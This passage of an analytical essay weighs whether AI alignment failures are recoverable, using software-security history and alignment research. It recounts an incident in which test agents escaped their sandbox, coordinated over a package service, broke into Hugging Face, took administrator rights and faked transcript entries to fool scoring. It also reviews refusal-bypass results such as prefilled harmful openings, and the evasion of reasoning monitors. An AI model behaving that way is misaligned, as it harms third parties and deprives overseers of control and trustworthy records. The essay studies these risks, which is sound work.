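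- A release that nobody can recall. The owner of a stolen database cannot get every copy back, and neither can the developer of an open-weight model.
- Loss of the ability to correct the system at all. Nobody can stop it, change it or switch it off any more.

After damage or a release, people can still limit the harm and try to prevent the next case. But once they can no longer correct the system, the harm can continue for as long as the system does.

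### What NotPetya destroyed

Insecure software has often led to permanent damage and to releases that nobody could recall. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a self-spreading program, by hijacking the updates of a tax program that many Ukrainian companies used. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an attack on a buffer overflow in Windows. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, but an unknown group published it in April 2017, and the agency could not take it back. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many companies had not installed it, and NotPetya could also use passwords stolen from one machine to enter patched ones.

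NotPetya scrambled its victims' disks and demanded a ransom, but paying did not help, because even the attackers could not recover the key. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Maersk was lucky to recover that quickly, because NotPetya had wiped every copy of the directory that its network needed to recognise users, except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline.

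Much of this loss was permanent, but NotPetya did not prevent Maersk's staff from unplugging machines, buying new ones and installing the patch. No software failure has yet taken away the ability of society as a whole to respond in these ways.

A single machine can lose its room for trial and error. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had foreseen that something would need fixing and had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Viking could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

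### The first critical try

Yudkowsky fears that humanity could end up in the position of Viking's engineers, with an AI system it can no longer correct. He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Nate Soares made a similar case in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), and in 2025 the two published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

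1. At some level of capability, a misaligned AI system could prevent people from correcting it, for instance by killing them.
2. Weaker systems do not fully reveal how a system at that level will behave.
3. So a method of alignment has to work the first time anyone relies on it at that level.

Critics have often read this as a claim that experiments on weaker models teach nothing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of switching between that claim and the more modest one above. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that everyone agrees people will learn something, and that the dispute is over whether they will learn enough before the critical try. One commenter on *Irretrievability* compared the critics to someone who is asked whether a painter will sell enough to pay the rent and replies that paintings bring in money.

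### Could one failure prevent correction?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined premise 1 in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He took the critical point to be when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguished four ways in which this could happen:

| Which AI systems could do it | What would have to go wrong | How hard it is to avoid, according to Carlsmith |
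|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Several that can coordinate | All of them join in | Harder, since people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several acting separately, within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time | Harder still, since preventing coordination is not enough |
| Several acting separately, over a long time | Many seek power, one after another | Easier than within a short time, since people can deal with each case before the next |

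Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, rejects premise 1 for any single new model. Transformer reports that he expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training, and have so far been only a modest step beyond the last ones. These are good reasons to doubt that one system will suddenly overpower everyone. They are weaker reasons to doubt that several systems could do so together, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies share any flaws it has.

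A misaligned system also has to try to resist correction. A commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that a model that cheats on its tasks, or generalises poorly from its training, may fail without trying to seize power. Lawfare's discussion of the book treats it as an open question whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Premise 1 is plausible for systems far more capable than people, especially if armies and power grids depend on them. But it is far from certain, and nobody knows how capable a system would have to be.

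### What weaker models can reveal

Soares illustrated premise 2 with a country that is considering making a man named Bob its dictator. The citizens could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. His good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because his neighbours in the town can still beat him up or deny him the job. In the same way, an AI system that cannot overpower its developers has reason to behave well whatever its aims are.

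A good theory of how the system thinks might fill the gap, but Soares doubted that it would work the first time in such a new setting. He compared it to Newton's mechanics, which for centuries predicted nearly everything people could measure. The few signs that Newton's mechanics would fail at very high speeds were small, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

Testing in advance has a similar limit. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes over 11 months of flight. Engineers on Earth can put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but, as Yudkowsky notes, they cannot reproduce 11 months without gravity.

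Yet people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as in Carlsmith's example of the Moon landing. Two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface and came back, so the first landing added only the last part of the descent. NASA was also dealing with well-understood physics, which was the same in a rehearsal as in the real landing. An AI system might behave differently in a rehearsal, since current models already act differently when they recognise a test.

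However, Samuel Marks, who led the experiment with the planted objective, has suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that this is already happening. But developers can learn only from the deception that people catch, and nobody knows what proportion that is.

Premise 2 is easy to accept because it says "fully", and hardly any test fully reveals how something will behave in a new setting. But because the premise is so weak, the conclusion does not show that failure is likely. Carlsmith remarks that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since nobody learns from being fatally poisoned, yet people drink from new bottles every day because poison is so unlikely. A high estimate of the danger from AI needs separate reasons to think that alignment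 is difficult and that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have such reasons, but the first-critical-try argument does not provide them.

### Small steps and survivable failures

Jan Leike of Anthropic thinks the gap between one model and the next is small enough to manage. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he told Transformer. Garriga-Alonso finds alignment easier than he had feared, because developers can fail repeatedly, survive and learn from their mistakes. Such views have become more common. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment made no further progress.

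A commenter discussing *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objected that gradual progress does not remove the problem. The commenter argued that however slowly people move from failures they can learn from to a failure that kills them, their methods must still work past that point. Yudkowsky said in his TED talk that one need only expect an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous to differ meaningfully from weaker ones.

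Small steps make methods more likely to carry over, because each model resembles the last one more closely. But behaviour can change suddenly even when power grows slowly. Suppose the citizens give Bob one more company of soldiers every month. For three years he has too few for a coup and behaves perfectly, and in the month when he has enough, he takes over. His good behaviour until then gave the citizens no evidence about what he would do once a coup could succeed. The example assumes that Bob always wanted power and knew when to wait. If he had been impatient or had misjudged his strength, the citizens would probably have caught him in a failed attempt.

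This is why it matters so much whether models form hidden aims and wait for an opportunity to act on them. If they mostly misbehave clumsily, as they do now, small steps should work well. Leike himself says that researchers are still working on "easy mode". Ryan Greenblatt thinks some methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but he told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman.

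### Twenty generations

How much learning helps can be put into rough numbers. Suppose developers build 20 more generations of models, and let *p*<sub>*n*</sub> be the chance that generation *n* causes an unrecoverable failure if no earlier one has. The chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>20</sub>)

The table starts with an illustrative chance of 5 percent and shows what happens when learning lowers it at different speeds.

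| Chance per generation | Chance in the 20th generation | Total over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 percent | 1 in 20 | 64 percent |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 1 in 148 | 36 percent |
| 5 percent divided by the generation's number | 1 in 400 | 17 percent |
| Halves each time | 1 in 10 million | 10 percent |

If each of 20 generations of AI has a 5 percent chance of causing disaster and nobody learns anything, the total chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent. If learning halves the chance with each generation, the total stays under 10 percent however many generations follow, and about half of it comes from the first. But the 20th generation would then have to be about 500,000 times safer than the first. Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible, has said that companies need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from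 nuclear reactors.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that dividing 5 percent by the generation's number is not enough in the long run, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Although the chance is a tenth as high by the tenth generation, the cumulative chance would reach 31 percent after 1,000 generations and keep rising slowly towards 100. At OpenAI's recent pace of one new version every 52 days, 20 versions take just under three years, although many versions are too similar to count as separate generations.

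Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object to the starting point. They expect almost no chance of an unrecoverable failure while models are too weak to cause one, and a very high chance after that. If 19 generations had no chance at all and the last had a 64 percent chance, the total would be the same as in the first row, but the record before the disaster would look as if developers had learned very well. A run of generations without catastrophe is therefore weak evidence for the fast-learning rows, and developers' responses to their smaller failures are more informative.

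### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious such failure so far happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. For each task, an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

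The agents were not supposed to have Internet access or contact with each other. But they could install software through a package service called Artifactory, and on 8 July one of them used it to leave a message asking for help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

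Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to learn how it worked and deceive it. They reached the Internet through an unknown flaw in Artifactory and found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find clues about the scoring. They ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this could have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flags. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

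Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's first useful alert came on 19 July, when agents were taking over part of its own research network. Its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. They blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and rebuilt the affected systems. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its known workloads using this family of models and locked away the weights, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model. It still found one more copy running on 29 July.

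OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

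### How well OpenAI learned from it

The intrusion supports Garriga-Alonso's view that many failures are survivable. It involved the first two kinds of irreversible harm on a small scale, since one agent copied private data into a public dataset and nobody can be sure of getting it all back. But people never lost the ability to correct the system, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents wrote their plans in plain words, and a few refused to take part. Agents tampered with their records to fool the scoring program, and METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and could read the agents' reasoning, found no case in which agents expressed a wish to deceive people by doing so.

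OpenAI also learned that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so it is now training its models to stop safely when a task looks impossible. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made it after using hindsight to improve its monitoring.

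The weeks before the attack give more support to the pessimists. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as describing signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the Internet. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and noticed that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found a new way to leave messages and another route to the Internet.

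OpenAI learned from the earlier failure, but the lesson did not carry over to the next attempt, even with a model of similar ability. Trial and error also improved the agents' methods along with the company's defences. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could already reach a message board and the Internet. The company found that the training had rewarded cheating by probing hidden files and network settings, and that this cheating had become more common during one training run.

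The agents also experimented with falsifying the records that people would need in order to correct the agents' behavior. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. A more capable system that wanted to avoid correction could begin in the same way. The case also weakens the hope that a model that only cheats will not seek power, since these agents collected passwords and administrator rights in order to cheat.

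METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's remedies work, so the evidence on how much OpenAI learned comes mainly from the company itself. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld two months later, is an early sign. OpenAI's tests caught the model's deception before release, but the model was still more deceptive than the one before it.

Learning from a failure also takes time. OpenAI took 38 days from the alert on 19 July to publish its full report, which is most of the 52 days it takes on average to release a new version. A developer that keeps releasing models while it investigates a failure may build the next one before it knows what went wrong with the last.

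## Whether alignment works better added late or built in early

With each new model, a developer can decide again when in training to add alignment measures. Most are currently added after pretraining, and according to the argument from insecure software, such measures will be weaker and more expensive than ones built in from the start. Since 2025, several teams have tested this claim by training otherwise similar models with and without early measures.

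### From filters to architecture

The table starts with the latest point at which a developer can add a measure and ends with the earliest.

| Where the measure goes | Example | Closest security measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A filter that blocks answers about weapons | A firewall that blocks known attacks |
| Post-training | Rewards for refusing such requests | None in software; perhaps security training for staff |
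| Pretraining data, by removal | Leaving out documents that teach the skill | Leaving a risky feature out of a program |
| Pretraining data, by addition | Adding stories in which AI systems behave well | None |
| Training objective | Scoring text for harm as well as predicting it | Loosely, a compiler that rejects unsafe code |
| Architecture | A separate channel for the owner's orders | Separate channels for commands and data |

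Filters closely match their security counterpart, because both leave the system behind them unchanged and fail when an attacker finds an input they do not detect. Post-training changes the model itself and is harder to match. Recompiling a C program with canaries also changes the program, but programmers know exactly what the compiler adds. Post-training is more like teaching employees not to open strange attachments, because success in both cases depends on how the learner applies a limited set of examples to new cases.

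Choosing a training objective is also only weakly comparable to choosing a memory-safe language. The compiler for such a language rejects code that breaks its rules, whereas an objective only gives unwanted behaviour a worse score. Proposals such as Scientist AI would change the objective, but they are still research. Architecture might offer the strongest protection, but there are few results to report. A separate channel for instructions would help against prompt injection, but that is a security flaw rather than an alignment problem, and nobody knows how to design a part of a network that would hold a model's aims.

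Even early measures act on a model only indirectly. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most alignment methods, including post-training, work by shaping the data a model learns from. Two networks can do equally well on the same data but compute their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in new situations.

Their argument uses a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. In an idealised form of training, the favoured solution is the one with the smaller value of

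*n* × *ℓ* + *λ* × log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *ℓ* is the solution's average loss and *λ* measures its complexity. Suppose that an aligned solution fits the data slightly better than a misaligned one, with a loss 0.01 lower, but is more complex, with a *λ* higher by 10. The aligned solution has the smaller value only if 0.01*n* is more than 10 log *n*, which requires about 9,100 examples. With 5,000 examples, this kind of training would favour the misaligned solution even though every example was correct. Developers do not train real networks this way, but the result is a reason to doubt that good data from the first day would guarantee good aims.

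### Refusals that are a few words deep

The best-known evidence that late measures are weak comes from how chat models refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions. Forcing its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that to 2.1 percent.

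People who begin a reply with an apology and a refusal seldom go on to give the instructions they were asked for, and a pretrained model has learned that pattern. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words.

To find out whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the aligned and pretrained models' predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

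*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log (*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the probabilities that the aligned and the pretrained model give to token *w*, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only refuse or comply. If the aligned model has a 95 percent chance of refusing at the first word and the pretrained model has a 5 percent chance, *D* is 2.65. If, fifty words into a harmful answer, the aligned model has a 10 percent chance of breaking off and the pretrained model has a 5 percent chance, *D* is only 0.02. The real models also differed by far the most in the first few tokens. When the experimenters supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

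Ordinary safety training has little effect on the later tokens of a response. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to correct one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, standard fine-tuning mainly changes the early tokens.

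With the usual loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token, training pushes up that token's score with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, then 1 − *p* is 0.95. Once "I cannot" is in place, the model may already give the next word a probability of 0.98, so 1 − *p* is only 0.02.

Further training can also weaken or remove these refusals, sometimes even with harmless data. Qi and colleagues found that this further training, too, changes the first few tokens most.

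Later work suggests that models can detect harm even when they don't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when the experimenter interrupts the answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Developers can use this signal to stop a harmful answer partway through. However, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off parts that two older open-weight models needed for reasoning did not make the models less safe. This fits the view that these models refuse by a simple habit.

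Developers can also make refusals deeper without starting earlier. Qi and colleagues did this by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, instead changed the order of the training examples. They started with examples where the untrained model's answer was already close to the safe one and moved to harder ones in three stages. Across three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, this cut harmful answers to unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points compared with random order, and it affected more than the first few tokens.

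Kumar and colleagues also found that in one of two popular training datasets, 82.2 percent of the answers marked as preferable were unsafe, because people comparing two bad answers had only picked the less harmful one. Safety training may therefore be weak partly because of carelessly prepared data, which a developer can correct at any stage.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it answers. The effect of the safety training is then spread over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. The paper still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it relies on the 2024 study for this, so the description is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. All of this research is also about refusing harmful requests, which protects against misuse, so it does not show whether a model's own aims are equally shallow.

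### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The strongest result for an early measure comes from removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of biological threats by filtering their pretraining data. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the total. The other was more lenient in the last part of pretraining, where a small classifier decided which of the documents flagged by the keyword search to remove.

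Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. In one test format, the models trained on filtered text did no better than guessing on the subject that had been filtered out, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

The main advantage of filtering early appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the missing subject. Previous safeguards that developers had added in post-training usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards used for comparison, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the subject. A late safeguard mostly suppresses knowledge that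 is still in the weights, so later training can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

This resembles a program that cannot open email attachments because nobody wrote the code for it. But a model can also use what it reads, and a filtered model answered well when the experimenters gave it a passage containing the answer. A post-training safeguard helped with that weakness, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think finding expert material to train on would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation.

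For misalignment, the more important limit is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees them can hardly guess them. Lying requires no special knowledge, so a developer could remove every document about fraud and its email assistant could still tell a customer that a lost parcel is on its way.

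### Teaching good behaviour early

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that removing harmful text can even backfire. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of text, then gave all of them the same kind of safety training. At that point the models looked about equally safe, with almost no harmful answers. The differences appeared after some further training on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety:

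| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 percent |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 percent |
| The above, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6 percent |
| The above, plus conversations in which an assistant refuses | 25.1 percent |
| The above, plus moral lessons | 20.0 percent |
| The full method, with warning tags on unsafe passages | 8.4 percent |

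The tags let the developer steer the model away from text it predicts would carry a warning. Models first trained with the tags in post-training had a rate of about 30 percent, compared with about 8 percent for models trained with them in pretraining. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags must come early. However, the models with late tags had ordinary pretraining, while the 8 percent figure matches the result of the full method, which also includes rewritten text and moral lessons. Those additions may explain part of the difference.

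The study is good evidence that testing a model right after safety training can miss a large difference. It covers only small models and, like the work on shallow refusals, deals with harmful requests from users.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to misalignment. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including discussion of films about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. A model trained on this text and then given the role of an AI assistant may predict that such an assistant would misbehave, and so misbehave itself. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

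They pretrained four models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. One read ordinary text, and another read text from which they had removed most mentions of AI. For the other two, about 1 percent of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. The models then answered thousands of questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The questions came from two kinds of source, and the invented documents covered only the situations in the articles:

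| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9 percent | 6 percent |

Adding good examples thus helped more than removing bad ones, as it did in *Safety Pretraining*. The result for the textbook questions matters most, because the model had read no documents written for them. Still, choosing between two written options is a very easy test of good behavior, and these models were too weak for longer tasks in which a model has to act on its choice.

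### Whether the gains survive later training

After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained early on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The benefit therefore lasted through post-training, but that post-training consisted only of imitating examples and learning from preferences. Tice and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning that developers now use for reasoning models. They also found that the early training did not prevent emergent misalignment.

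OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misaligned AI. The third copy had no midtraining. OpenAI then trained all three to solve mathematics and programming problems through examples and reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

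On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved about equally well, and somewhat better than the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. When the models worked as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

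OpenAI suggests that training a model on any kind of text about alignment may make the subject more prominent for it, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. The company tested only one set of documents at one stage, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Even so, this discouraging result is the best available evidence about durability, because the later training resembled what developers do in practice.

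In his essay of September 2026, Pachocki gives a reason to expect such results. He describes two kinds of alignment training in use:

- Developers reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning. Usually another AI model judges whether an action fits a written set of principles. This works well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training covered and on how the model extends the lesson to others.
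- Developers rely on what a model learned in pretraining, by adding suitable text or by steering the model towards the well-behaved characters it has read about. This can cover many situations nobody thought of, but strong later training can erode it. A model that has to achieve very hard goals can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever works.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face illustrate the weakness of rewards. They respected a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but did other things just as clearly outside their task. Pachocki says recent security incidents with another company's model were likely an example of the weakness of pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) studies whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations can have broader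 and more lasting effects.

If Pachocki is right, alignment built in early does not last the way memory safety does in a language like Rust. Memory safety lasts because the Rust compiler applies the same rules each time a programmer changes the code. A neural network has no such check. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights that hold what the model learned from stories about honest assistants, and if dishonesty earns more reward, nothing in the earlier training prevents the model from becoming dishonest.

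Some evidence favours the opposite view, that early habits are hard to change. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiaming Ji and others in which language models resisted further training and tended to return to what they had learned in pretraining. Both views can be right if the outcome depends on the amount of later training and what it rewards. A few billion tokens of polite conversation may leave a model's expectations about AI mostly intact, while long training on hard problems with flawed rewards may change them substantially. Such training is less likely to fill in missing knowledge than to erode good habits, because rewarding a model for solving programming problems does not teach it virology.

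An early measure could still be worthwhile even if later training eventually overwrites it. A model that acquires an unwanted aim during post-training might behave well only to preserve that aim. Starting post-training with nearly the right aims may make this less likely. Tice and colleagues propose this as a benefit of their method but have not tested it.

### The cost of alignment training

Early alignment measures seem to take little computation. The figures come from research models because the leading developers do not seem to publish how much of their training goes into alignment.

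| Measure | Extra computation or text | Measured loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | 0.83 percent of training computation | None found |
| Adding stories of aligned AI (Tice and colleagues) | About 1 percent of tokens | 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests |
| Midtraining on alignment documents (OpenAI) | 340 million tokens | No significant difference |

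Developers often pretrain models on 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, and 340 million tokens is less than 0.01 percent of that. Late safety training can also be small. In the post-training that Tice and colleagues used, about 7 percent of the example conversations concerned safety. If those were of average length, they made up about 0.05 percent of all the text the model was trained on.

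Some of these figures make the method look more efficient than it is. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed few calculations, but it ran on 80 graphics chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is about 14 percent of the roughly 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train a model of the same size. However, a developer can reuse the filtered text for later models, which spreads the computing time across them.

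Rewriting text takes more computation than filtering it. Maini and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights to write 100 billion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, writing a token takes about 2 operations per weight and training on one takes about 6. By that estimate, the rewriting took as much computation as training their 1.7-billion-weight model on about 157 billion tokens. For a model a hundred times larger, it would equal the computation of training on about 1.6 billion tokens.

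*Alignment Pretraining* also reports larger losses of ability on some tests than the average suggests. The model trained on text about aligned AI throughout pretraining scored 11 points lower than the ordinary one on two of the seven tests, one of science questions and one of everyday physical reasoning. Some of the difference may be chance, because each model was too expensive to train more than once, but a commercial developer would not ignore a loss that large.

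There is no comparable total for security retrofits, and much of the expense and work they require takes a different form. Network operators would have to buy new routers to use BGPsec, and Android's programmers had to learn a new language, though it seems to have saved them time later. Such burdens are spread across many owners and programmers, while the expense and work of aligning a model fall mainly on its developer and do not increase with the number of users. Filters and monitors are an exception, because they use some computation for every request.

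Early measures take the most compute to test. In the study of automated alignment researchers, an AI agent had about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt at a post-training repair. The 20,000 chip-hours used for one small pretraining run would be enough for about 40,000 such attempts. A developer can try a late measure and, if it fails, try another the same afternoon, but may get only a few chances a year to test a measure that requires new pretraining. So an early measure that takes little compute to apply can still end up less effective than a late one that more people have had time to improve.

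### Moving a measure earlier

Developers can reduce this cost by adding documents about aligned AI near the end of pretraining instead of throughout. Tice and colleagues trained a finished pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them from such documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout, with less than a tenth as many of them. A team could therefore try several sets of documents on one pretrained model before deciding which to include from the beginning in the next one.

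Software developers seldom get such chances. When Google started to write Android's new code in Rust, it had to leave most of the old C and C++ in place. A developer that pretrains a new AI model produces all of its weights again, and can keep its old filters while it tries intervening earlier in training. Suppose a company's email assistant invents delivery dates. The developer can add a filter this week that checks dates against the order system, reward the next version for admitting that it does not know, and add suitable documents to the pretraining data for the one after that. The company keeps the same order system and email accounts throughout.

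Some safety measures are already being applied earlier in development. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, as well as training models to refuse. None had explained exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked, which makes it harder for other developers to copy the method.

Developers also get fewer chances to build alignment in early than the release of a new version every few weeks suggests, because they often reuse a pretrained model for several versions. Some text about safety may also do harm if it is included in pretraining. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussions of chain-of-thought monitoring could help a model infer when someone is reading its reasoning, so developers may want to remove those documents while adding stories about honest assistants.
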